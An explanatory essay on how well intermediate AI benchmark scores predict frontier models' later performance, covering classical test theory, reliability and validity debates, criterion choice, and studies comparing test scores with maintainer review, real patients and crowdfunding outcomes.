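# How well intermediate AI benchmarks predict the performance of frontier models

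## What it means for a benchmark score to predict later performance

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers use benchmarks to compare models and to predict how future models will perform. Suppose a laboratory has just trained a language model and scored it on current tests, such as short programming problems, a mathematics exam and some science questions. The planners want to know how well the model's successor will do on software projects that would take a skilled engineer several days. They can't test the successor because it doesn't exist yet, so they have to base their prediction on the new model's scores, earlier models' scores on the same tests, and a few results from long projects that some of those earlier models attempted.

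Psychologists and educators have worked on the human version of this problem for about a century. A college wants to know which applicants will earn good grades, but before admitting them it has little more than a test score and a school record. In psychometrics, the theory that grew out of such cases, the outcome to be predicted is called the criterion. The college's criterion is grades, and the laboratory's is success on long projects. An intermediate benchmark is any measurement of a model used to predict a criterion that comes later or is harder to measure. Frontier models, whose future matters most, are those at or near the best performance available at the time.

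Intermediate benchmarks come in three common forms. The simplest is an ordinary test score used as the middle step of a forecast. The planners might extend the trend in scores on the short programming problems to estimate the successor's score, and then use the earlier models, for which they have both numbers, to convert that estimate into an expected success rate on long projects. The second form is a score from a smaller or partly trained model. A laboratory choosing between two sets of training data will often train a small model on each set, or test a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), and use the result to estimate the score of a large model that it can afford to train only once. The third form is a capability index, which combines many results into a single number per model. An analyst may use one in the hope that it tracks the criterion better than a single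 test does.

### Observed scores, true scores and reliability

Run the same model twice on the same test and the two scores will usually differ a little, because language models choose their words partly at random. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, work with three main theories of measurement error. The plainest of them, classical test theory, is enough to get started. It splits every observed score X into two parts:

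X = T + E

T is the true score, the average the model would get over infinitely many independent repetitions of the same measurement. E is the error, the difference between one observed score and that average. If a model with a true score of 62% gets 65% on one measurement, the error is +3 points.

The theory assumes that the error averages to zero, that it is uncorrelated with the true score (strong models are not systematically luckier than weak ones), and that a model's error on one test is uncorrelated with its error on another. The first two follow from defining T as an average. The third can fail, for example if a laboratory runs two benchmarks through the same faulty server and the lost answers lower both scores.

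Now take a whole set of models. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the usual measure of how far their scores spread. Since true scores and errors have no correlation, their variances simply add up:

Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Reliability is the share of the total that comes from real differences between the models:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

It runs from 0, where luck accounts for every difference between the scores, to 1, where luck accounts for none.

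Suppose the true scores of a varied set of models have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 points, and the errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. The reliability is then 100 / (100 + 9), or about 0.92. For a group of frontier models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same test has a reliability of 9 / (9 + 9), or 0.5. Reliability depends on the models tested as well as the test, so a figure calculated from a mix of old and new models can make a benchmark look much more reliable than it is at the frontier.

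The same ratio works for AI benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of Truong and Koyejo's textbook *AI Measurement Science* (2026), connects X = T + E to a finer breakdown of the variance, with separate parts for the model, the item (a single question or task), the pairing of the two and a remainder. According to another chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, noise makes up 30% of the variance at a reliability of 0.7, so picking the top scorer partly selects for luck. If the planners in the opening case start their forecast from the best score in a batch, they probably start a little too high.

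Despite its name, a true score includes the effects of any flaws in the instrument, because its definition holds the instrument fixed, as Individual Psychometrics' *Reliability* points out. Averaging removes random errors but not persistent ones. Many language models, for instance, favour certain positions in a multiple-choice list. If the right answer on some test is option A more often than it should be, a model that tends to choose A gains points on every repetition, and those points go into T rather than E. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains that because position bias is consistent, reliability stays high and adding more items of the same kind does not average the bias away.

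### Validity and the validity coefficient

The usual definition of validity comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition defines it as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use (quoted in Bandalos, 2018, *Validity*). Shepard (2016) defends this wording because it treats interpretation and use as a single idea, so a test needs evidence for each specific purpose. For example, a benchmark may be valid for ranking models on short programming problems without any evidence that it can forecast their performance on multi-day projects.

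The older way of sorting the evidence, which is still useful, comes from recommendations that the American Psychological Association issued in 1954 and that Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Content validity is how fairly the test items sample the tasks that the tester cares about. A benchmark of "coding ability" that consists only of short Python functions leaves out debugging and system design. Criterion validity is how the scores relate to an outcome outside the test, and the tester may have no interest in the test's content. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but who might still use a block test because its score predicts something the employer does care about.

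Construct validity applies when a tester wants to measure what psychologists call a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) shows why it matters to distinguish a construct from a criterion, which can be measured directly. Suppose an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One might claim that it will also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, which anyone can check by giving it the questions. One might instead claim that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, which goes much further beyond the same evidence.

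Forecasting needs criterion validity first of all, and the usual measure of it is the validity coefficient, the correlation between benchmark scores X and criterion scores Y across a stated set of models:

r = Cov(X, Y) / (SD(X) × SD(Y))

The covariance in the numerator is positive when models that score above average on the benchmark also tend to score above average on the criterion. Dividing by the product of the two standard deviations puts the result on a scale from −1 to 1.

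Cronbach and Meehl thought the correlation coefficient was nearly sufficient for pure prediction. They imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The coefficient, along with a statement of how the experimenter chose the students and ran the study, adequately describes the test's predictive validity. Asking for "another interpretation" would make no sense, because nobody has interpreted anything yet. More evidence is needed once someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety.

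Criterion validity is called predictive if the tester obtains the criterion some time after the test, and concurrent if both come at about the same time. Bandalos's example of predictive validity is the SAT, the American college admissions test, which students take before they earn the college grades it is supposed to predict. A typical concurrent study checks whether a quick group test can replace a slow individual one.

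Concurrent validity is easy to mistake for predictive validity with AI models, because an analyst can run every test in the same week. Suppose the planners give fifteen existing models both the short programming problems and the long projects, and find a correlation of 0.9. This is evidence of concurrent validity, and a decent case for using the short problems in place of the long projects on similar models. It does not show that a score from March predicts a result in December, when models may be trained differently. To show that, the planners need data in which the scores were recorded before the results they are meant to predict.

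A college uses a student's SAT score to predict that same student's grades, whereas a laboratory has scores from one model and wants to predict the performance of another. In the two-step forecast, the laboratory first guesses the successor's test score, then uses that guess to predict the successor's success on long projects. The validity coefficient covers only the second step, so even with a coefficient of 0.9, the forecast can be badly wrong if the guessed score is. Small-model tests avoid this mismatch by calculating the correlation across training recipes (choices of data and settings) instead of across finished models. Each recipe yields one small-model score and one large-model result.

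### Why a benchmark can have one property without the other

Stanford AIMS Lab's validity chapter describes a coding benchmark with excellent internal statistics. The rankings of the models barely change when the benchmark is run a second time. But its developers took the items from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top scorers are the models whose training data included that site. These models are recalling particular solutions. Their advantage is real and repeatable, so it counts as true score in classical test theory, and the reliability is high. Yet most readers would wrongly conclude that these models are the best programmers.

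The opposite case is a test with the right content but too little of it. For example, experts might carefully choose ten software projects to match the work a laboratory cares about. Model A succeeds on any given attempt with probability 0.6 and model B with probability 0.7, a difference that could matter a good deal in practice. Each model tries each project once. If the attempts are independent, B finishes ahead of A only about six times in ten. They tie about one time in six, and A, the weaker model, finishes ahead nearly one time in four. In a set of models where half perform like A and half like B, the true scores have a variance of 0.0025 and the errors have a variance of 0.0225, so the reliability is 0.1. The ranking is close to useless, even though an expert reviewing the ten projects would find nothing wrong with them.

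Unreliability therefore limits prediction, even when the tasks are well chosen. The error in a score is random, so it is unrelated to performance in December. Under the assumptions of classical test theory, a validity coefficient cannot exceed the square root of the benchmark's reliability, except by chance in a small sample. For the ten projects, that ceiling is about 0.32. Higher reliability raises the ceiling but does not guarantee better prediction, as the memorised coding test shows.

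### The dispute over what validity is

Bandalos notes that no definition of validity satisfies everyone in the field. In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists would have defined it as a correlation. Guilford, whom Bandalos quotes, wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". Edward Cureton took a more careful position in 1951, according to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*. He held that validity is how well a test does the job people use it for, and that it can be defined as the correlation between the actual test scores and the "true" criterion scores. A forecaster could accept this definition.

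Correlating a test with a standard works less well when the test is meant to measure a construct such as reasoning ability. There is no agreed standard of reasoning ability, and if there were one, people might not need the test. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2003) adds two difficulties. First, a test's scores rise along with many attributes at once, so if measuring is just correlating, everything measures everything else to some extent. Second, classical test theory can't fix this by defining the construct as the true score. The true score is by definition the average score on the test itself, so every test would measure its construct perfectly, including the coding test with memorised answers.

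*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a stricter and simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The coding benchmark does not meet this definition, because differences in memory cause the differences in its scores. On this view, a correlation with a later outcome may be useful, but it does not make a test valid.

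Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service holds the rival position. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. On this view, validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself, and correlations with a criterion are one of several kinds of evidence for it. Messick also includes the social consequences of using the scores in this judgement. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, describes the disagreement as being over whether validity is a property of measuring instruments or of inferences.

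AI evaluation researchers have used both positions. Stanford AIMS Lab defines validity by the causal account but works with a version of Messick's, on the grounds that causes cannot be read directly from scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, doubts that the causal account suits language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute rather than to behave as if it did. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's own approach, which defines a construct by its expected relations with other constructs and with test results. These relations are hard to test on people, who tire of taking tests, but comparatively easy to test on a model by running more benchmarks.

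A forecaster can ignore much of this. The planners want an expected success rate on long projects, and they can get one without deciding whether "coding ability" exists inside a model. The amount of computing used in training might predict that success rate rather well, though nobody would call it a test of programming skill. *Prediction and Validity* makes the general point that a measurement can be useful for prediction without being evidence of construct validity. Messick similarly treats excessive reading demands as a flaw in a test of subject knowledge, but as relevant when prediction is the only concern and the outcome being predicted also requires reading. By the same reasoning, a programming test that depends heavily on following long instructions may predict success on long projects better than a purer test would.

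The cause of benchmark scores matters when conditions change. Suppose the past models that had memorised the most tutorial solutions were also the largest, and did best on long projects because of their size. The memorised coding test would then have a high validity coefficient, and forecasts from it would work for a while. If a developer then filtered the tutorial site out of the training data, the next model would score lower on the test but do no worse on long projects. A forecaster could not have predicted this from the old coefficient, but one who had asked what produces the scores would have expected it. Asking that question is probably the most useful thing a forecaster can take from Borsboom and colleagues, and it does not require believing that a model has a single inner trait of coding ability.

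Messick held that validation never finishes, because whether a score keeps its meaning in new groups and settings is always an open empirical question. For a forecaster, each generation of models is a new group. The social consequences of using a score also have some bearing on forecasting. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that developers of models in the higher-risk class take on many more obligations. Developers facing this classification have a reason to manage the score itself, and doing so can weaken its relationship to the criterion it used to predict.

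## Choosing the outcome to be predicted

A benchmark's predictive validity is specific to a criterion, a set of models and a period. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) shows how much depends on the criterion. Across 23 language models, scores on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous references in everyday sentences, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with performance on a task about people's false beliefs. (A rank correlation compares the order of the models instead of their exact scores.) On another task, which requires working out what a speaker implies, several benchmarks of the same kind had negative correlations under one of the two scoring measures, so using them to choose a model for that task would have tended to produce a worse choice.

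All 23 models have open weights and between 1 and 72 billion parameters, so the 0.88 figure is weak evidence about the strongest commercial models of 2026 or about later models trained differently.

Ideally, the outcome to be predicted is the one the decision depends on. That outcome is often slow, expensive or hard to score, so analysts use a stand-in, such as another benchmark, a larger model trained by the same recipe, human preference or a limited sample of real work. They need to consider the stand-in's cost, its reliability and whether it shares flaws with the predictor. Shared flaws are easy to miss because they usually inflate the correlation.

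### Another benchmark

Using a second, automatically scored benchmark as the outcome takes some computing time but no human judges. With enough items it can be very reliable, which an analyst can check by running it again. But two benchmarks often share the same flaws. If a model's training data included the answers to both, for instance, its scores on both rise, and the correlation rises without the predictor being any more useful elsewhere. OpenAI describes a related problem with coding benchmarks built from open-source projects. The problem description, the accepted code and the tests don't always match, because people developed them together over many messages, and tests written for one specific change can reject other correct solutions. Two benchmarks built this way may agree partly because both reward a model for guessing what the original programmer did.

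The choice of second benchmark also matters a great deal. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) tested whether machine translations of MMLU, a large English exam benchmark, can replace tests written in the local language. It compared the rankings of 29 models on seven pairs of tests in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian. Agreement was highest for native tests whose content overlaps with a school curriculum. Ignoring ties, both tests put about 19 in 20 pairs of models in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.89). Agreement was lowest for a test of facts about Sweden, at about 3 in 4 pairs (tau of 0.51).

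Strong models tend to do well on everything, so the team also checked whether the translated score improved predictions that already used model size and a language-proficiency test. It clearly did for four of the seven pairings, marginally did for two, and did not for the test of facts about Sweden. The Sweden test was also the only one on which models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, so either the local content or the answer format could explain the result.

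Gevers and Daelemans tested a less direct prediction, from commonsense benchmarks to eight tasks that seem to need common sense in richer contexts, such as recognising sarcasm or following the order of events in a dialogue. They used four established benchmarks, a revised version of each, and three control tests of grammar, mathematics and science. They used leave-one-family-out validation, which fits a regression on five of the six model families, predicts the scores of the sixth, and repeats this for each family. Models in a family tend to resemble each other, so leaving out one model at a time would have made prediction too easy.

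The reported R² compares the squared errors of the predictions with the errors from always guessing the average. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average, and negative for anything worse. Predictions of accuracy from model size and the control tests alone had an R² of about −0.28 on the false-belief task and 0.04 on TRIP, a task about physical states and the consequences of actions. Adding the commonsense scores raised these to 0.48 and 0.45. For presupposition, which concerns what a sentence takes for granted, R² reached only 0.24. Three other tasks had a positive R² on only one scoring measure, and every predictive model for sarcasm and for speakers' emotions had a negative R².

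Benchmark rankings are not much help to someone choosing a model, because the 23 models moved six places on average between a benchmark ranking and a task ranking. Repairing the benchmarks didn't help either. WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with the false-belief task.

The successful predictions also call for some caution. Gevers and Daelemans tentatively suggest that the false-belief task and TRIP are easier to predict because they are closer in form to the benchmarks. They also scored every benchmark and task from the probabilities that a model assigned to a list of answers. This was sensible for a fair comparison, but a model that handles this answer format well would score higher on both the benchmarks and the tasks being predicted.

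### Larger models and human preference

When a laboratory uses small models to choose a training recipe, the natural outcome to predict is the score of a large model trained with the same recipe. This score is expensive to obtain because each data point needs a large training run, and its reliability is hard to establish for the same reason. Two runs of one recipe with different random starting points will finish with slightly different scores, but few laboratories would pay for a second large run to measure the difference. The small and large models also usually learn from the same data and take the same test. If the test answers have leaked into that data, both scores may rise, and the recipe with the most leakage may look best at both sizes. A small model can therefore predict a large model's score well even when neither score is a good guide to performance on anything else.

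Researchers measure human preference by asking people which of two answers they like better. This costs more than an automatic test but much less than following a model through months of work. Individual choices are noisy. Averaging many of them gives a steadier ranking but doesn't remove a bias that most raters share, such as a liking for long or confident answers. A language model used to score a benchmark can have the same bias, particularly if its developers trained it on human ratings. The benchmark scores and human preferences will then agree because of the shared bias rather than the quality of the answers.

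Published evaluations often leave out the information needed to judge the raters. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. The sample was not random, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

Some evaluators save money by replacing people with simulated users. Caban describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated and real customers on retail tasks. Agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer. The simulations also made agents look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones. Because the error changes with difficulty, a correction that works for today's tasks could be wrong for harder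 ones.

### Results of real work

Performance in real work is the outcome closest to what most forecasts are for, but it is usually the hardest to measure. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents, has tried to measure how much AI tools speed up software developers. Its first experiment, with data from February to June 2025, found that the tools made experienced developers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with a second experiment, which began in August 2025. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Developers who ran several agents at once could not reliably record how long each task took. Given these problems,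 a benchmark that failed to predict the second experiment's results would not necessarily be a bad one.

Medicine has an advantage here because hospitals already keep detailed records. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models and found that 60% used public benchmarks based on medical exams. The most common, MedQA, describes a patient and asks a multiple-choice question. Researchers have compared human doctors' licensing exam scores with their later careers, but Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume the exams work the same way for language models.

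They suggest matching each MedQA description with the charts and diagnosis codes of similar real patients, then checking whether a model's accuracy on the exam questions predicts its accuracy on the real cases. In proof-of-concept experiments with clinical data, they found significant gaps in the validity of popular medical benchmarks. Thellmann and colleagues cite the work as evidence that high benchmark scores do not predict real-world performance. Hospital records are an imperfect standard too, since a doctor can record the wrong diagnosis, but those mistakes are unlikely to be the same as the flaws in an exam.

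*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested models on fundraising results that could not have leaked because they did not exist yet. The study used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had launched after every model's training data ended. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, 870 comparisons in all, and predicted which would raise more. After the fundraising ended, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between each model's predictions and the money raised. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74, compared with 0.45 for the best of three trained investors.

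They then regressed this forecasting skill on benchmark scores for 19 models. Only Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, had a statistically significant association with it. On its own, it accounted for 32% of the variance in forecasting skill, compared with 9% for the programming test LiveCodeBench and 4% for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These percentages correspond to validity coefficients of about 0.57, 0.30 and 0.20.

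The researchers suggest that forecasting depends more on combining ideas than on recalling facts. They may be right, but they call the analysis exploratory, and it covers only 19 models. An increase of one standard deviation on Humanity's Last Exam was associated with an increase of 0.084 in the rank correlation (standard error 0.029), compared with 0.045 (standard error 0.034) for LiveCodeBench. The plausible ranges overlap considerably, so the study does not establish that Humanity's Last Exam is the better predictor. Although the models made genuine predictions about the projects, the regression is evidence only of concurrent validity.

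The tournament also shows that after choosing an outcome, we still have to choose how to score the predictions. The investor with a correlation of 0.45 chose five projects that together raised 50% as much as the five most successful ones. A group of 346 managers recruited online had a combined correlation of only 0.19, but their top five raised 85% as much as the most successful five, because their mistakes were mostly about mediocre projects. The managers were the better guide for someone with money for five investments, so a benchmark chosen for its rank correlation might be the wrong one for that person.

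### Passing the tests and passing review

Software offers the most direct comparison between a benchmark's automatic scoring and the judgement of people who do the work. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), and the benchmark counts the problem as solved if the patch passes a set of tests. In the real project, a maintainer would also have to agree to merge the patch.

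METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%.

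After this adjustment, the rate at which maintainers would merge the models' patches was still about 24 percentage points below the rate at which the patches passed the tests. The standard error was 2.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Maintainers rejected some patches because the code was ugly or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they did not fix the problem or broke something else.

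The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good patches by models about as often as good patches by people, which is hard to check. If some maintainers recognised the old human patches, the 68% would be too high and the adjusted gap too wide. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally have, and the models had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The sample covers 95 of the 500 problems.

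A forecaster could simply subtract a steady gap of 24 points, but a growing gap would be a bigger problem. METR estimated that the merge rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When it kept only the four models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. A reanalysis on the blog Entropic Thoughts found that a constant merge rate fitted slightly better than a rising one, and concluded that language models had not become better programmers in over a year. The data covered only five models, too few to settle the question, and newer models have since made that conclusion out of date. METR's *Notes*, which run to 16 November 2026, list no later comparison with maintainers, so the direct evidence stops at models from autumn 2025.

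METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller comparison, helps explain why tests can miss so much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the attempts and thought none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed. They estimated that those four needed 26 minutes of repairs on average, compared with the 1.3 hours people had taken to do the original tasks. Problems with formatting or typing appeared in 8 of the 11 attempts that failed the tests and 3 of the 4 that passed. The sample is tiny, but if the pattern holds, we could learn almost nothing about formatting or typing from whether an attempt passes the tests. Both projects have strict standards, and the gap between passing the tests and being ready to merge may be smaller in projects with looser standards for documentation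 and style.

Stricter tests are one possible remedy. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements that maintainers raised in code reviews into separate automatic tests, for 303 tasks across 75 projects. This is cheaper than hiring maintainers for each new model, but it can only cover requirements that someone can write as a test. Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) re-examined 60 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests but failed a stricter set, and judged eight of them correct. For seven of these, the stricter test required a detail that the problem description never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function. Of 30 patches that had passed both sets, three were wrong.

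A maintainer's approval also does not guarantee that the code works as intended. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged changes by coding agents that were supposed to make software faster, and nine of them either produced no significant gain or made the software slower. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by five coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. An organisation that cares about maintenance costs should probably count repairs in the months after a merge, even though this criterion takes longer to collect.

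### When the criterion is too noisy

A benchmark's defenders can attribute most of these findings to problems with the outcome measure, often fairly. Random error in the outcome weakens a correlation just as error in the benchmark does, and a small set of models can produce a low correlation by chance. For example, Gevers and Daelemans had only 31 items for the task about speakers' emotions. If a model's true score were 50%, its measured score on a test of that length would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which could easily hide a real relationship.

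The venture tournament has the same problem, and Csaszar and colleagues collected enough data to estimate its size. They repeated the exercise with 26 new projects and found a correlation of about 0.54 between the models' rankings in the two rounds. If both rounds measure the same skill, the criterion's reliability is about 0.54, and even a perfect benchmark should correlate with it at no more than 0.73. Compared with that ceiling, the observed correlation of 0.57 for Humanity's Last Exam looks rather good. The second round was harder because more projects raised almost nothing, so the reliability estimate is rough. Analysts can correct a correlation for noise in the criterion if they have a decent estimate of its reliability.

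Noise does not explain everything, though. The sarcasm task and TRIP each had about 100 items, yet the commonsense benchmarks helped to predict TRIP but not the sarcasm task. The sarcasm scores could still be less reliable if the models were all about equally bad at the task. Random error also tends to pull correlations towards zero, so it is a poor explanation for the significant negative ones. The METR gap also remained after an adjustment for inconsistent maintainers.

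Having a good explanation for a weak correlation doesn't show that the true correlation is strong. Testing that requires measuring the criterion again or adding models. How to treat noise also depends on the purpose of the forecast. A laboratory that wants to know a model's underlying success rate can treat noise in a small trial as measurement error. An investor who will back five ventures once gets only the results of those five, so luck is part of the outcome the investor needs to predict.

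### A forecasting question in full

The planners from the opening example want to know how well their next model will do on software projects lasting several days. To make this a question that a benchmark could help to answer, they should start with the decision. Suppose they are considering whether to let the model attempt every such project first. By hand, an average project takes an engineer 24 hours. If the model goes first, an engineer spends 8 hours reviewing the result and does the whole project by hand if it isn't good enough. With a success rate of p, the expected time is

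8 + 24 × (1 − p) hours

which is less than 24 when p is above one third. This leaves out computing costs and assumes that failed attempts are worthless, which is a little harsh.

The criterion could then be how many of 100 projects, drawn at random from the company's backlog in July 2027, the model completes well enough for an engineer to merge the code without changes. The model gets one attempt at each project, with the company's usual agent software and a fixed computing budget. Reviewers are not told who wrote the code, and a second engineer reviews every fifth project to measure how often reviewers disagree. Because the projects are private, the model is less likely to have seen the solutions.

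The population might be fifteen models released since January 2026 that can run in the same software. The planners would record each model's benchmark scores before any model attempts a project. They then make a forecast about the company's next main model on 1 January 2027 and score the forecast by 30 September 2027. If the model isn't ready by July, they drop the question.

How accurate the forecast must be depends on how close it is to the one-third threshold. If the planners expect 45%, an overestimate of 12 points would reverse the decision, so a method that is typically wrong by 15 points is not good enough. The same method would be good enough if they expected 75%. The criterion must also be measured accurately enough. At a success rate of 45%, a trial of 100 projects has a standard error of about 5 points, while a trial of 25 has one of about 10, nearly the whole 12-point margin.

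Reviewing 100 projects to reach that accuracy takes 800 hours per model, or 12,000 hours for the fifteen earlier models whose results the planners need to calculate a validity coefficient. They could instead review 25 projects for each earlier model, which would take 3,000 hours, and keep the full 100 for the model they are trying to predict.

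## Measuring how reliable a benchmark is

The planners can't calculate a benchmark's reliability directly from its definition because nobody can observe a true score. They have to estimate it by repeating part of the measurement and seeing how much the scores change, and the estimate depends on which part they repeat. Running the same programming problems twice with the same settings shows how much the models' random choice of words affects the scores, but not whether a different set of problems would have ranked the models differently.

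### Where the error comes from

| Source of error | Example | How to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | The test happens to include many topics that suit one model | Test the models on other items, or compare two halves of the test |
| Sampling of answers | A model solves a problem once and fails it the next time | Run the same items again with the same settings |
| Prompt format | A model does worse when the instructions are reworded | Reword the prompt without changing the task |
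| Graders | One grader accepts an answer that another rejects | Have a second grader score the same answers |
| Wrong answer keys | The key marks a correct answer as wrong | Have experts check suspicious items, since repeated runs reproduce the mistake |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise due to the choice of items from the noise due to variation in a model's answers. The variance of a model's result on a randomly chosen item is the variance in its chance of success between items plus the average variance between attempts at the same item. Rerunning the benchmark measures only the second part. Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and each model answers a given question the same way every time. B will win by two questions on every rerun. But across fresh sets of 100 questions, each model's score would have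 a standard deviation of about 5 questions, so B's lead is very little evidence that it is the better model.

Some leaderboards publish error bars that are too narrow because they leave out sources of variation. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks, and its error bars count only the variation between reruns of those tasks. They don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) recalculated the error bars to allow for the choice of tasks and of harness (the software that runs the agent), and they then overlapped for all 16 pairs.

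The effect of the prompt is harder to predict. In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) compared scores on the original wording of eight tasks with average scores over many rewordings. For seven small open models, the two scores differed systematically in 38 of 56 comparisons, by as much as 15 percentage points. The original wording of a task could overstate one model's score and understate another's, changing their ranking. The score of GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, shifted by up to 8 points, but newer models may be less sensitive to wording.

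In Messing's analysis of MMLU, by contrast, average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt, and the choice of wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording to 70%. Analysts who find a large prompt effect should probably read some of the answers before concluding that the models are sensitive to wording.

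### Four ways to estimate reliability

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the scores from two runs. If the errors in the two runs are unrelated and equally large, this correlation equals the reliability. A model can take the second test with no memory of the first, which people can't do. The method's weakness is that it counts anything the two runs share, such as the items or the prompt, as part of the true score.

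The split-half method needs only one run. The analyst divides the items into two halves, correlates the models' scores on them, and corrects for the fact that each half is shorter than the full test:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.47 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.64. This is a special case of the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a test K times as long as one whose reliability is ρ:

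new reliability = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80. Doubling it to 100 items raises the reliability to 0.89, and doubling it again raises it to 0.94. This calculation assumes that the new items are as good as the old ones.

The result of a split depends on which items land in which half. Cronbach's alpha avoids the choice by averaging over every possible split. For k items,

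alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of total scores)

where each item's variance is taken across the models. If success on one item says nothing about success on the others, the variance of the totals is roughly the sum of the item variances, and alpha is near 0. If strong models tend to succeed everywhere, the totals spread out much more and alpha approaches 1.

Alpha comes out too low when some items separate strong models from weak ones much better than others do, which is common in AI benchmarks. McDonald's omega, a similar coefficient, allows for this by giving each item its own weight. Alpha can also come out too high, for instance when several questions depend on the same passage and a model that misreads it gets them all wrong. Neither alpha nor the split-half method picks up errors caused by the prompt format or the grader, because all the items in a run usually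 share them.

The standard error of measurement converts a reliability back into points:

SEM = SD(X) × √(1 − reliability)

If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90, the standard error of measurement (SEM) is about 1.6 points, and a 95% interval extends about 3.2 points above and below a model's score.

### A benchmark with 500 items

Sometimes an analyst has only the total scores, but can still get a rough estimate. Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 items correctly, trying each once. If the items are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error is

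√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018

or about 1.8 percentage points. This covers both the choice of items and the sampling of answers. The error variance is the square of that, 3.2, and the reliability is 1 minus the error variance divided by the variance of the observed scores.

Across all models, old and new, the observed scores might have a standard deviation of 20 points, which gives a reliability of 1 − 3.2/400, or about 0.99. Among frontier models, the standard deviation might be only 3 points, which gives 1 − 3.2/9, or about 0.64. The SEM is 1.8 points in both cases, so the reliability is lower among frontier models only because their scores are closer together.

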